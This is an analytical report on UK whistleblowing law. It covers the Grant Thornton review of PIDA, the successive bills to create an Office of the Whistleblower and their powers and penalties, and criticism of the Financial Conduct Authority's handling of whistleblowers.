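Participants and earlier writers found the law's main terms vague or too narrow, especially "worker" and "public interest". The most persuasive evidence comes from employers and regulators, who have less reason than whistleblowers to complain. Both told Grant Thornton that they accept reports from people the law may not protect, such as volunteers and suppliers, because they want to know about problems. Someone can therefore follow an employer's policy and learn only after being punished that the law does not cover them. However, the limits are not always clear. One interviewee had brought a claim as a non-executive director, though not for unfair dismissal.

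The same mismatch affects what a report is about. A financial services worker said their employer had told them their concerns met the legal test, but a tribunal later decided otherwise. An employer in a focus group said it struggled with the public interest test because the same misconduct might pass if a senior manager was responsible but fail if a junior employee was.

The fullest figures are for disclosures to regulators, whose annual reports record a total of 193,260 over the five years. The annual total rose from 38,351 in 2019–20 to 52,065 in 2020–21, then fell to 48,972. Regulators in three sectors received 96% of the disclosures, and one body dominated each sector: HM Revenue and Customs, the Care Quality Commission and the Pensions Regulator.

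Grant Thornton took the overall rise as a sign that people had become more willing to report. It assumed that the flaws in the data had stayed the same from year to year, which is doubtful. Some regulators counted every concern they received, while others tried to count only those that might qualify for legal protection. When the Pensions Regulator changed its policy for 2022–23, its count fell by 99.9%. Another regulator said its figure dropped sharply once it excluded reports that did not qualify. Changes in record-keeping could explain much of the trend.

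Most of the whistleblowers interviewed had found it easy to identify the right regulator, often through their own experience or with advice. This is harder for others, such as those in retail, construction, manufacturing and technology, which have no prescribed person of their own, or in health, where several bodies share responsibility. One regulator said that as many as 90% of the disclosures it received were outside its remit. Regulators gave a mixed picture of the box on the tribunal claim form that lets claimants alert them. One earlier study suggested that tribunals rarely pass the information on, while a regulator said that it did receive the forms but that they were often about matters it did not cover.

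### What happens to a report

Several whistleblowers told Grant Thornton that their employers had ignored their concerns or set up a sham investigation. One employer dismissed concerns that an outside investigator later confirmed. The literature suggests that about a quarter of workers knew of misconduct at work, more than half of those did not report it, and employers investigated about a quarter of the concerns they received. On those figures, about three in every 100 workers would know of misconduct, report it and see it investigated.

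A low rate of investigation does not always mean neglect. One employer said it formally investigated 10% to 15% of disclosures, and another said the vast majority of the concerns it received were grievances or personnel matters. Advice-line figures are harder to explain this way, but they come from people who sought help. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 2nd July 2025* (2025) records an MP saying in a debate, shortly before the report came out, that over 40% of the whistleblowers Protect spoke to in 2024 had reported being ignored.

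One employer's account suggests that the law has some influence even without a duty to investigate. Its investigators treated all reports alike, but its senior managers took a disclosure more seriously if it might qualify for legal protection, because it then posed a greater risk to the organisation.

Whistleblowers generally expected regulators to investigate their concerns, but many regulators treat a report as intelligence, which they add to what they know about an organisation and may use when planning inspections. Some have no power to investigate individual concerns, and others lack the staff. Their contact with whistleblowers ranged from regular updates to none after the first report. Regulators often cannot reveal what they have done because of confidentiality, so a whistleblower may not know whether they acted.

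### Protection, redress and culture

Most of the whistleblowers interviewed said that their employer had harmed them for speaking up. They described suspensions, pay cuts, malicious allegations and, in some cases, being sued for defamation or reported to a prosecutor. Grant Thornton did not check their accounts or assess which kinds of harm the law already covers. Protect's more recent *Impact Report 2025* (2026) similarly found that 71% of callers to its legal advice line reported being victimised, bullied or pushed towards resignation. The rate among all whistleblowers is probably lower, since these callers needed advice.

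Many interviewees had learned about their legal rights only after reporting, and were surprised that regulators could rarely protect them. Only the financial regulators have a clear mandate to investigate retaliation. One focus group member said a regulator had advised that resigning seemed to be the only option.

Some employers try to prevent retaliation, although the law does not require them to. One assesses the risk at the start of each investigation. It asks, for example, whether the whistleblower works in a small team or has already raised the matter with a manager, since either could reveal who made the report. Another keeps asking about victimisation for up to six months after the investigation ends. Anonymous whistleblowers can still be identified, and one regulator said that when it asked an organisation about a concern, the organisation sometimes worked out who had raised it.

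On redress, participants described the same problems of proof, cost and delay that the tribunal figures suggest. Some said that internal grievance procedures can take so long that whistleblowers miss the three-month time limit for a claim. One said that the limit had forced them to sue before their employer had finished dealing with their grievance, which immediately made the dispute more hostile. The six-month limit that applies from October 2026 should help. One claimant who won and stayed in the job said that the employer continued to retaliate by blocking their promotion, and that they had no way of taking the matter back to the same judge.

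Several people who had won their cases still viewed the experience negatively, and one said they were financially worse off than if they had never raised concerns. Another was happy with the process so far. Most of the whistleblowers thought speaking up had not been worth it. A few would speak up again, and one had already reported wrongdoing at a second employer after losing a job for doing so at the first.

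The evidence on culture is the weakest. More organisations now have whistleblowing procedures, but Grant Thornton could not tell whether PIDA was responsible. Employers' comments suggest that other motives matter more, including managing risk, keeping the trust of staff and saving money. One employer credited its procedures with preventing between 5% and 10% of thefts. Most of the eight employers interviewed did not regularly consult the government's guidance, and one had never heard of prescribed persons. Regulators in health and finance impose their own requirements.

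Some of the criticism was of whistleblowers. One participant described a worker at risk of losing their job who had allegedly reported a concern for tactical reasons. Members of a whistleblowers' focus group also said they had seen spurious or malicious claims and thought employers needed some protection. Whistleblowers have little to gain from saying this, so their account is better evidence that such claims exist than employers' complaints are, but nobody could say how common the claims were. A few participants were content with the law, and one regulator called it one of the clearer pieces of legislation it dealt with.

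### The suggestions for change

Grant Thornton also collected ideas for reform from the literature and from participants. Grant Thornton's *Appendices A to K* list more than 60. They include:

- extending protection beyond workers, for instance to suppliers
- requiring organisations to have reasonable procedures for receiving and responding to concerns
- making it an offence to harm a whistleblower
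- making the employer prove that it did not retaliate
- banning non-disclosure agreements in settlements
- paying rewards, as the United States does

Many of these ideas conflict. One proposal was to limit any extension of protection. Some people wanted a clearer public interest test, while others wanted to abolish it. Proposals for tribunals ranged from using specialist judges or juries to taking whistleblowing cases away from tribunals altogether.

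Suggestions for a central body included a single office or ombudsman to which people could report, an independent investigator of retaliation with the power to fine employers, and an adjudicator or oversight body for whistleblowing cases. One institution could combine these functions, but someone who wants a simpler place to report does not necessarily want a new investigator or judge. Employers disagreed even on the simplest version. One, in a sector with no obvious regulator, preferred a central body, while others thought specialist regulators made sense.

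Grant Thornton did not recommend any of these suggestions. It did not assess their cost, feasibility or likely effect, and it warned readers to interpret them cautiously. It also split existing bills into their separate elements, so the list includes many parts of an Office of the Whistleblower but no whole bill for one. The research therefore does not endorse such an Office, and opponents cannot cite it as evidence that the present system works, because Grant Thornton reached no overall conclusion about that.

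### Late publication and mixed readings

The research finished roughly on time, but the government took more than a year to publish it. The department first expected to finish it by autumn 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *Review into the UK whistleblowing framework*, and in October it moved the date to the end of the year. On 18 March 2024 the business minister Lord Offord (2024) wrote to two peers that the research was complete and that the aim was to publish the evidence and next steps "as soon as practicable".

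Labour won the general election in July 2024. That November the new government's employment minister, Justin Madders, said only that ministers would consider options to review the framework "in due course", as Parallel Parliament records, and did not mention that a review was already finished. In June 2025 Julian Smith MP (2025) was still asking for a publication date. The department released the report on 14 July 2025, almost 16 months after Lord Offord's letter. By then the interviews were at least 18 months old and the latest tribunal outcomes more than four years old. The change of government explains some of the delay. The Department for Business and Trade's publication page, *Review of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* (2025), notes that the previous government commissioned the work but gives no reason for the delay.

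The charity Protect welcomed the report as support for its campaign. Its *Whistleblowing Framework Review* accepted that the report contained "no concrete recommendations" but said it revealed "significant gaps". Protect used the findings to argue for wider protection, a duty on employers to investigate, and an easier test for dismissal claims, under which whistleblowing need only be one of the reasons for the dismissal. Protect had supplied literature for the research and taken part in it, so its agreement with the report is not independent confirmation.

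WhistleblowersUK, Protect and Parrhesia, the three organisations that Grant Thornton had named as helping with the research, responded in a joint open letter in September 2025, *UK whistleblowing law is stuck in 1998*. They asked for a statutory code of practice and an independent Whistleblowing Commissioner with enforcement powers. The Commissioner would sit within a new Integrity and Ethics Commission, unlike the separate Office that WhistleblowersUK has campaigned for. They also wanted ministers to keep a duty to investigate that the House of Lords had added to the Employment Rights Bill, but the duty did not become law.

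The letter cited Protect's estimate that failures to act on whistleblowers' concerns had cost taxpayers at least £426 million across three scandals: the Post Office's wrongful pursuit of sub-postmasters, the collapse of the contractor Carillion, and the murders of babies by the nurse Lucy Letby. The estimate does not show how much of this loss any particular reform would have prevented.

Employment lawyers mostly read the report as a case for reform. The law firm Hill Dickinson (2025) concluded that the law was "due for an update". Paterson presented the collected criticisms as findings, while noting that the researchers had reached no formal conclusion. National Law Review's *A Good Start* (2025) described the suggestions as the reviewers' own recommendations, although Grant Thornton had expressly said they were not.

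In November 2025 the minister Kate Dearden told Parliament that Grant Thornton's report had made no formal recommendations but had provided useful analysis. According to Parallel Parliament, she also accepted that the whistleblowing framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended", a more direct judgement than any in the report.

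## What the bills for an Office of the Whistleblower would create

Since 2020, three parliamentarians have brought at least six bills to create an Office of the Whistleblower, and two of the three have also tried to add one to a government bill. The six were private members' bills, which come from MPs or peers who are not ministers and seldom become law without government support. None got past its second reading, the first general debate on a bill. Grant Thornton broke the bills into separate ideas, which makes it hard to see how much they differ. The 2021 version would have put a support service alongside PIDA. The fullest version would have abolished PIDA and given the Office most of the work that employment tribunals now do in whistleblowing cases.

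### Baroness Kramer's short bills

Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, sponsored three of the six bills. The law firm Browne Jacobson notes in *Bill to establish an "Office of the Whistleblower"* that attempts in 2020 and 2021 failed. The 2021 text, UK Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill*, has four clauses. It would have given ministers a year to set up the Office by regulations. The Office would have been a point of contact for people who wanted to make a disclosure, and would have kept a panel of accredited law firms and advisory bodies to support them. It could have given directions to whichever bodies ministers named in the regulations, and consulted on whether to amend or replace PIDA.

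The Office would also have run a support fund and could "provide financial redress" to people whose disclosure it judged to have harmed their employment, reputation or career. A whistleblower would not have had to prove that the employer broke the law. But the wording suggests that the Office would have paid the redress, and an employer that retaliated would have paid nothing. The bill named no source for the money and set no penalty for a body that ignored the Office's directions. It also kept PIDA's definition of a protected disclosure, so volunteers and most self-employed people would still have had no protection.

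The Lords debated this bill in June 2021. That December the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks whether bills give ministers too much power to make law by regulation, criticised the bill in its *14th Report of Session 2021–22* (2021). The bill did not specify what kind of body the Office would be, who would appoint its members or who would audit it. The committee wanted Parliament to settle such matters in the bill itself, though it acknowledged that backbenchers lack the officials and professional drafters who help ministers.

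### Whom the fullest bill would protect

Baroness Kramer introduced another, much longer bill in June 2022, UK Parliament's *Protection for Whistleblowing Bill*. Its 28 clauses are the most detailed official design for an Office. She told the Lords that lawyers working with the all-party parliamentary group had developed the bill, with a critical contribution from WhistleblowersUK.

Clause 2 of the bill defines a whistleblower as anyone who has made, is making or intends to make a protected disclosure, whether or not they are a worker. This would cover a volunteer, a supplier or a patient's daughter. It would also cover someone whom an employer wrongly suspects of being the source of a report. The bill would protect people connected with a whistleblower too, and those who help with a disclosure, such as a colleague who finds the documents.

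The bills would add breaches of regulatory rules, mismanagement of public funds and abuse of authority to PIDA's categories of wrongdoing, and ministers could add more by regulations. A disclosure could go to the Office, to an employer or regulator, or to anyone else "to whom it is reasonable" to make it. This single reasonableness test would replace PIDA's detailed conditions for going to a journalist. It would be simpler, but whistleblowers would be less certain whether their disclosure would pass.

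Clause 1 may be less protective than the present law in one respect. PIDA protects a worker who reasonably but wrongly believes that something unlawful has happened. Clause 1 drops the belief test and requires that the disclosure "relates to" one of the listed matters and that the person made it in the public interest. A sympathetic tribunal might read "relates to" broadly enough to protect an honest mistake, but the clause does not guarantee that protection.

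The duties fall on "relevant persons": employers, bodies acting for groups of employers, regulators, public authorities, organisations with a legal duty to safeguard people, and others whom ministers might add. They must not harm anyone for whistleblowing or allow others to do so. They must also co-operate with the Office and follow its standards when dealing with each disclosure. An employer's duties extend to whistleblowers it does not employ, so a company that dropped a supplier for reporting it could be in breach. The definition does not include individual colleagues, although a worker can sue them personally under the present law.

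### The Office's powers

The Secretary of State would appoint the head of the Office, called the Whistleblowing Officer, and the board that oversees the Officer's work. A minister would therefore choose the people who police whistleblowing in government departments. The Office would report to Parliament, and to the Scottish Parliament and the Senedd on matters within their powers. These provisions would settle some of the committee's questions about the earlier bill.

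The Office's first task would be to write minimum standards for handling disclosures. These would have to cover confidentiality, screening and investigation methods, referrals to other bodies, what to tell the whistleblower and what to report to the Office. The Office would have to consult Acas, the British Standards Institution and ministers, and both Houses of Parliament would have to approve each standard before it took effect. The Office could accredit an organisation's internal reporting scheme if the scheme met the standards.

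Baroness Kramer said in the second reading debate, published by Parallel Parliament (2022), that the bill "ensures that disclosures are followed by investigation and action". The bill's text is weaker, making action on concerns one of the Office's objectives and requiring standards on how to investigate. A duty to investigate any particular report would exist only if the Office wrote one into the standards and Parliament approved it.

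Clause 7 deals with the Office's own investigations. Ministers would have to make regulations that let it assess disclosures, refer them to regulators and, in four situations, investigate them itself:

- the whistleblower has no access to an accredited scheme
- the whistleblower reasonably believes that someone is punishing or obstructing them for using the scheme
- using the scheme would risk the concealment or destruction of evidence
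- the Office sees a serious or imminent risk to the public

The regulations would also give the Office powers to enter and inspect premises. Baroness Kramer described a "compact office" that would set standards and investigate cases only where there was no regulator to do it. She was answering a minister who had objected that the Office proposed in her previous bill would be swamped by overseeing 35,000 investigations a year. The four grounds for investigation are much wider than her description. Hardly any employer would have an accredited scheme on the day the Office opened, so it could investigate almost anything, though it would not have to. The next section considers whether it could handle the workload.

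The rest of the Office's powers take the form of two kinds of notice and two kinds of order.

| Power | When the Office could use it | What it could require | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice | It reasonably needs the information for its work, or for investigating an offence | Information from anybody, except legally privileged material and most self-incriminating evidence | When the time for appealing runs out, or after 24 hours in urgent cases |
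| Action notice | Someone is breaking its standards, or has broken them and is likely to do so again | Any steps it considers appropriate | The same |
| Redress order | It concludes that a relevant person has harmed somebody for whistleblowing | Steps to put things right, with compensation for any loss and no upper limit | No rule |
| Interim relief order | It considers the order reasonably necessary to protect a whistleblower during an investigation | Any relief it considers appropriate | No rule |

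The notices could be slow to take effect. Under clause 17, the time limit for appeals must be at least 12 weeks, and an ordinary notice cannot take effect until it has passed. If the recipient appeals, the notice has no force until the appeal ends. An employer could therefore withhold documents in the meantime without breaking any rule, unless the Office declared the matter urgent and gave reasons. The employer could then ask the tribunal to set aside that declaration.

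### One report under the 2022 bill

Current whistleblowing law would not stop the company from deleting the email that the accounts clerk from the earlier sections sent her finance director about invoices for visits that no carer had made. Under the bill, the company would make the first decision about her email, but it would have to screen and assess it as the standards required and tell her as much about the outcome as they specified.

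After her demotion on 28 September, she could go to the Office without waiting for the company to finish. The Office would decide whether her report was frivolous, malicious or vexatious and, if it was none of these, refer it to the relevant regulator, perhaps the Care Quality Commission. The Office could also investigate the invoices itself if the company had no accredited scheme, or if she reasonably believed that the company was punishing her for using one.

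The regulator would decide what to do about the invoices. Because regulators are relevant persons, it would have to follow the Office's standards. If it breached them by filing her report away, the Office could serve it with an action notice, which no public body can do now. The Office could require the regulator to follow a proper process but could not tell it what to conclude. The police and prosecutors would still be responsible for any fraud prosecution.

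After the company dismissed her on 2 November, she could ask the Office for interim relief. The seven-day deadline would not apply, and she would not have to show a "pretty good chance" of winning. The Office could make an order if it thought one reasonably necessary to protect her interests while it investigated, and it could presumably tell the company to keep paying her. Agency workers could also ask for interim relief, which is now available only to employees. She would have six months from the demotion or dismissal to complain to the Office, or longer if she could not reasonably have complained in that time.

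The Office would then decide whether the company had punished the clerk for the email. Clause 10 requires the Office to assume that it had, unless the company proves otherwise on the balance of probabilities. This goes further than the rule in discrimination cases, because the clerk would have to show only that she made a protected disclosure and suffered harm.

This would matter most if the company had mixed motives. The bill has no equivalent of the "main reason" test, which could defeat her dismissal claim under current law. If annoyance at the email was part of the managers' motive, the company would struggle to prove that she was not dismissed as a consequence of the email, so the Office would probably order compensation for the dismissal as well as the demotion.

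The company could appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against decisions by public bodies such as HM Revenue and Customs. The tribunal would consider the facts and the law afresh, and could hear evidence that the Office had not seen. Either side could then appeal to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law. An employer could therefore still force a full hearing about why it dismissed her, the question employment tribunals decide today. The bill does not settle whether the company would have to pay her in the meantime.

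The main difference at that hearing would be who argued the clerk's case. Baroness Kramer told the Lords that an employer would face the Office, "not a lonely whistleblower with few resources". She cited Dr Raj Mattu, whose seven-year legal battle left him with a bill of £1.48 million and compensation of £1.22 million. But the Office would argue the clerk's case only if it had ruled in her favour. If it refused her a redress order, she would have to appeal against the Office, at her own expense unless someone else paid.

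### Penalties, offences and the end of PIDA

A company that ignored a notice or an order would face a civil penalty of up to 10% of its annual global turnover, capped at £18 million. If the home-care company had a turnover of £6 million, it could pay up to £600,000. The cap would only affect companies with a turnover above £180 million. Baroness Altmann, a Conservative peer who supported the bill, asked why the penalty was capped at all, since a very large multinational might treat £18 million as a cost of doing business. For an individual, the maximum is 10% of gross income or £50,000, whichever is lower.

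These penalties would go to the Office, and Baroness Kramer said they would pay for it. She described them as fines on those who retaliate against whistleblowers, but clause 19 would let the Office penalise only someone who disobeyed one of its notices or orders. A company that sacked a whistleblower and then promptly paid the compensation would owe the Office nothing. If employers generally complied, the Office would have little income from penalties. The bill allows public money for costs that ministers incur, so taxpayers could make up the difference, but it contains no estimate of what the Office would cost.

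The bill also creates criminal offences, which the Office could prosecute. Intentionally or recklessly harming a whistleblower would carry up to 18 months in prison, a fine, or both. This offence depends on breaking the duty in clause 3, which applies to employers and other organisations, so it is unclear how easily prosecutors could use it against the individual manager responsible. Lying in response to an information notice, or destroying evidence to frustrate one, would also be an offence.

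Two further clauses cover other ways of silencing people. A confidentiality agreement could not stop anyone, worker or not, from making a protected disclosure, and the Office could declare such an agreement invalid. Nobody could sue a person for making a protected disclosure, which would help whistleblowers like those who told Grant Thornton they had faced defamation claims. A person on trial for revealing information unlawfully could argue in their defence that they had made a protected disclosure, or reasonably believed they had. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, told the Lords about people who had signed the Official Secrets Act and were repeatedly warned not to take their concerns, including concerns about serious sexual violence, outside their workplace.

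Clause 26 would repeal PIDA. Workers would lose their right to bring whistleblowing claims in an employment tribunal and would depend on the Office instead. Employees with enough service could still claim ordinary unfair dismissal. Baroness Altmann reported concerns about abolishing PIDA before the Office was well established. Ministers could bring clauses into force on different dates, so they could open the Office before repealing PIDA, but the bill would not require them to do so.

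The bill contains several drafting errors. For example, it lets the Office prosecute offences in "Part 3", but that part covers appeals and the offences are in Part 5. A committee could easily have corrected this, but the bill never reached committee stage. According to Parallel Parliament's *Protection for Whistleblowing Bill 2022-23*, the bill's last stage was its second reading on 2 December 2022, and it fell when the session ended.

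### The Commons bills

Mary Robinson, the Conservative MP who chaired the all-party group, introduced a Whistleblowing Bill in the Commons on 26 April 2022, just before the session ended. In January 2023 she proposed an amendment to the government's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill. WhistleblowersUK's *The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill brings whistleblowing front and centre* describes the amendment as repeating the proposals in her bill. The Act that Parliament passed later that year did not create an Office of the Whistleblower.

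She reintroduced her bill on 24 January 2024. According to its long title (the formal statement of its purposes), on UK Parliament's *Whistleblowing Bill* page, the Office would have set, monitored and enforced standards, provided advice, "direct[ed] whistleblowing investigations" and ordered redress. The bill would also have created offences and repealed PIDA. In April 2024 the Commons committee on levelling up and housing sent her a letter of support, *Private Member's Bill* (2024), on behalf of the members who had attended its discussion. The bill got no second reading before that year's general election, and she is no longer an MP.

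WhistleblowersUK's 2022 draft, *Whistleblowing Bill*, closely matches Baroness Kramer's longer bill, with the same definition of a whistleblower, notices and orders, and maximum penalties. But the draft uses "complaints" for both reports of wrongdoing and allegations of retaliation, and gives whistleblowers six months to make a complaint. Read literally, this might prevent someone who discovered a two-year-old fraud from reporting it to the Office unless the Office agreed to extend the time limit. Kramer's bill reduces this risk by calling reports of wrongdoing "disclosures".

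Gareth Snell, the Labour MP for Stoke-on-Trent Central, introduced the latest bill on 18 December 2024 under the ten-minute rule, which gives an MP ten minutes to argue for a proposal. Parallel Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower* (2024) notes that such a bill has little chance of going further without unanimous consent or government support. The bill's long title, on UK Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill* page, gives the Office the same functions as Mary Robinson's bill but leaves out the new offences and the repeal of PIDA. The page lists no published text. Parallel Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill 2024-26* records that the bill had no further debate and fell with the 2024–26 session.

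The missing repeal makes a large practical difference because, if PIDA stayed in force, a worker could choose between the Office and an employment tribunal. Without PIDA, a worker who distrusted the Office would have no other whistleblowing claim. WhistleblowersUK's *The Office of the Whistleblower* (2026), a set of questions and answers about the bill, says twice that the tribunal will remain an alternative. But it refers readers to the organisation's bill page for the full text, and the published draft repeals the sections of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* on which whistleblowing claims depend. It also lists criminal offences among the bill's contents, although the long title of Gareth Snell's bill does not mention any. MPs would need to know which version the proposal's supporters now want before judging it.

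WhistleblowersUK's account of funding also differs from its draft. It says fines will be the Office's source of income and promises that any surplus will go to the Treasury. Under the draft, penalties go directly to the Office, with no rule about a surplus. The organisation's account of rewards is closer to the draft, which contains no payment for information but would let ministers give the Office power to set up "schemes for the recognition of whistleblowers". WhistleblowersUK says the Office would make decisions about rewards.

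| Proposal | Who it covers | Main powers | Sanctions | Funding | PIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baroness Kramer's short bill, 2021 | People who make disclosures under PIDA | Directions to named bodies, advice panel, support fund, redress | None | No source named | Stays, but the Office may consult on replacing it |
| Baroness Kramer's long bill, 2022 | Anyone who reports, intends to report or is suspected of reporting | Standards, investigations, notices, redress and interim relief orders | Penalties up to £18 million, and prison for up to 18 months | Penalties, with public money for ministers' costs | Repeals it |
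| Mary Robinson's bills, 2022 and 2024 | Anyone, in WhistleblowersUK's draft | Standards, advice, directing investigations, redress | Offences; the draft has the same maximum penalties as the 2022 Lords bill | In the draft, the same as the 2022 Lords bill | Repeals it |
| Gareth Snell's bill, December 2024 | Not defined in the long title | Standards, advice, directing investigations, redress | No offences in the long title | Not covered in the long title | No repeal in the long title |
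| Baroness Kramer's amendment, 2025 | Workers | Standards, reporting service, support, notices and orders | Fines up to 10% of turnover, with no cash ceiling for organisations | No source named | Amends its provisions |

### The 2025 amendment and the present session

Baroness Kramer tried again during the passage of the Employment Rights Bill. Amendment 95, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate*, would have placed an Office within the existing law and kept the worker's right to sue. It limited the term "whistleblower" to workers whose disclosures related to their employment, dropping the 2022 bill's protection for the general public. But it would have let any dismissed whistleblower take their case to the Office, even if nobody had named whistleblowing as a reason for the dismissal.

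The amendment would also have made it an offence to harm a whistleblower intentionally or recklessly, punishable by a fine but not by prison. Employment tribunals would have heard these cases, which would have been odd because they decide disputes between workers and employers and do not try crimes.

Peers never voted on the amendment. On 16 July 2025, two days after Grant Thornton's report came out, Baroness Kramer told the Lords that she would not move it, in recognition of the report's importance. The report had made no recommendations, but she called it "jaw-dropping" and said that the government now had no choice but to begin fundamental reform.

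She did ask for a vote on Amendment 96, which would have required ministers to make regulations within six months obliging certain employers to take reasonable steps to investigate disclosures. It would not have created an Office. The duty would have covered employers with at least 50 employees, those with a turnover or balance sheet of £10 million or more, and those in financial services or otherwise vulnerable to money laundering or terrorist financing. Ministers would also have had to widen the circumstances in which dismissing a whistleblower is unfair. Protect had been pressing MPs and peers for similar changes. The Lords added the duty to investigate to the bill, but the Act does not include it.

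Liberal Democrat MPs raised the Office again on 23 February 2026, during a Commons debate about Lord Mandelson. The minister Darren Jones replied that he was "happy to look at those details" when they wrote to him, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026). He did not commit the government to creating the Office.

Nobody appears to have introduced a bill for an Office in the 2026–27 session. WhistleblowersUK's answers, last updated in May 2026, still give December 2024 as the date a bill was last introduced. Private members' bills cannot carry over between sessions, so a new sponsor would have to start again from first reading.

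## Whether an Office would work better than the present system

Supporters of an Office of the Whistleblower make four main complaints about the present system: reports go uninvestigated, regulators treat whistleblowers unevenly, help comes only after people have lost their careers, and nobody enforces standards. There is evidence for each, but the remedies differ. A body that enforced standards, for example, would not also have to award compensation.

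### The four complaints

Callers to Protect's advice line and whistleblowers interviewed by Grant Thornton described employers who ignored their reports. Protect's (2025) open letter on the duty to investigate gives evidence of what employers lose by ignoring reports. It cites a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which tips uncovered 43% of fraud cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees provided over half of the tips.

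Sometimes many organisations hear a warning and none acts. In the 2022 Lords debate on the longest of the bills, published by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Featherstone described the case of Dr Kim Holt, a paediatrician at a Haringey child health clinic run by Great Ormond Street Hospital. She said the two of them took Dr Holt's concerns about staffing to the police, the council, the local NHS and the hospital's board. In 2007 the clinic failed to spot the injuries of Peter Connelly, a toddler who died soon afterwards. Investigators later judged the clinic unsafe. Dr Holt could already report to several organisations, so an Office would have helped only if it could make them respond.

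Baroness Kramer said in the same debate that some regulators are very diligent, while others see whistleblowers as "emotionally troubled people" and do not use skilled investigators to sift their reports. She also said it was hard to know whether to report wrongdoing in education to the school, the local authority, Ofsted or the Department for Education. Protect's *Whistleblowing regulator, Commissioner or Ombudsman?* counts more than 90 prescribed persons and finds robust arrangements only in some sectors, such as finance and health.

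Civil servants in particular lack an independent body to go to. Protect (2026), in a briefing for MPs, says the Civil Service Commission considers only breaches of the civil service code and often sends cases back to the department concerned. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, went to the BBC about the withdrawal from Afghanistan because she did not trust her department to investigate. She lost her security clearance and, in 2022, her job. An employment tribunal eventually found that the Foreign Office had acted unlawfully in removing both.

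Her case also illustrates the third complaint, that the law helps only after the damage is done. Baroness Altmann told the Lords about a friend in the City who reported financial irregularities only because she had already decided to retire. The friend believed she would otherwise never have worked there again. Even those who win often receive too little compensation. Lord Sharkey put the average award at around £28,000, while lawyers had told Baroness Kramer that it costs at least £40,000 to get to a tribunal.

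An Office could intervene earlier, while a whistleblower still has a job, but it could not make other firms hire someone they regard as a troublemaker. Early advice can help even without new powers. Lord Shinkwin said that when he raised concerns at a charity, Protect's helpline put him in touch with a solicitor, which allowed him to leave on his own terms.

The fourth complaint is the easiest to establish, because employers outside certain regulated sectors need not have any whistleblowing arrangements. Sybille Raphael, Protect's legal director, reports in *Whistleblowers need employment rights* that only 31% of workers in a YouGov survey commissioned by Protect knew how to raise a concern at work. She contrasts this with finance, where firms now have whole teams that investigate concerns and protect whistleblowers. Larger firms might have set up such teams anyway, but the contrast suggests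 that rules enforced by a regulator change what employers do.

### The Financial Conduct Authority and Simon Andriesz

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is a difficult case for both sides of the argument. It has some of the most developed whistleblowing rules in Britain and, unlike most regulators, takes an interest in how employers treat whistleblowers, but it has also drawn some of the fiercest criticism.

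Simon Andriesz, a former Wall Street broker who died by suicide, spent years asking the FCA for protection, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Whistleblower’s death leads to day of reckoning for UK regulator*. Criticism of the FCA's handling of whistleblowers dominated its annual public meeting on 6 October 2026 (Investment Week, *FCA annual meeting dominated by whistleblower handling criticism*, 2026). The same day, a group of MPs called for an independent investigation, according to Law360's *MPs Call For Whistleblower-Handling Probe As AGM Hijacked*. A week later, the Commons Treasury Committee questioned the chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, about the FCA's planned review (Investment Week, *Treasury Committee probes FCA leadership on whistleblower enquiry and Palantir relationship*, 2026).

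The FCA published the review's terms of reference on 2 November. EconoTimes' *FCA Expands Andriesz Whistleblower Review, Sets Spring 2027 Report* (2026) says the review will examine whether the FCA met its legal duties and followed its own procedures when it handled his reports, including his concerns that he had suffered detriment. It covers the period from 2017 or earlier to 2026. A progress update is due in January 2027 and the final report in spring, later than the FCA first planned. The final report will therefore come after the government's consultation closes on 8 January, but it may come before ministers respond.

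Until then, nobody outside the FCA can say with confidence whether it failed Mr Andriesz. However fair the review is, members of the FCA's own board are running it. The non-executive directors commissioned it, and one of them, Lea Paterson, is leading it.

The FCA did much the same in 2024, when two former employees alleged that its chair, Ashley Alder, had not kept their identities confidential. The board's senior independent director, Richard Lloyd, investigated. The FCA's *Senior independent director review into whistleblowing concerns* reports his conclusion that the chair had not followed the policy "to the letter" in two complex cases. City AM's *FCA ‘strengthens’ internal whistleblowing policy after backlash* describes a report by a group of MPs that called the treatment of whistleblowers inside and outside the FCA "alarming". The MPs' report included accusations that the regulator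 failed to act on intelligence and sometimes harmed the people who supplied it.

The Complaints Commissioner, an independent official, reviews complaints about financial regulators. In one case, a former employee of a financial firm had reported concerns about its controls and conflicts of interest in 2023, and asked in September 2025 for a review of what the FCA had done with the information. The Complaints Commissioner (2026) rejected the complaint six months later. Because this outside review exists, Protect's *Campaign for a new Whistleblowing Bill* slightly overstates the case when it calls regulators "unaccountable" for how they treat whistleblowers, at least in finance. But it is right that a whistleblower can bring a PIDA claim only against an employer, and the Commissioner can recommend a remedy to the FCA but cannot impose one.

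An Office with the powers in the 2022 bill could have investigated the FCA from outside and ordered it to follow proper procedures. A sceptic could reply that the FCA already has expertise, money and a clear mandate, and that if these were not enough, a new body might develop the same faults. Anyone who set up an Office would have to decide who would hear complaints about it.

### The objections and the replies

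Ministers' most common objection was duplication. In the 2022 debate Lord Callanan, then a business minister, said one body could not have the expertise to advise more than 80 prescribed persons on how to investigate disclosures. He also feared that a single standard would stop regulators adapting to their own sectors. The Earl of Minto repeated the objection for the government in 2023 and warned of "a confused landscape", as Parallel Parliament's *1 Earl of Minto debates involving the Home Office* records.

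WhistleblowersUK replies that the Office would refer a report to the existing regulator and monitor how the regulator handled it. The Office would investigate directly only where there was no suitable regulator or where several shared responsibility. Cases of shared responsibility could be numerous, since regulators' roles overlap in health and education. Baroness Kramer said that regulators had told her privately they would welcome expert help, though she could not name them.

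Lord Browne responded to the objection by asking for data showing that the present system works. Lord Callanan answered that prescribed persons had received over 50,000 disclosures in a year, but that figure does not show whether regulators stopped any wrongdoing.

Even some supporters of a new body worry about duplication. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Submission on Whistleblower Protection Authority Bill 2025* (2025) supports investigations by a whistleblower authority but objects that the Australian bill would give it work that other regulators already do. The Commission also wants a "no wrong doors" rule, under which people who report to the new authority get the same protection as if they had gone to the specialist body.

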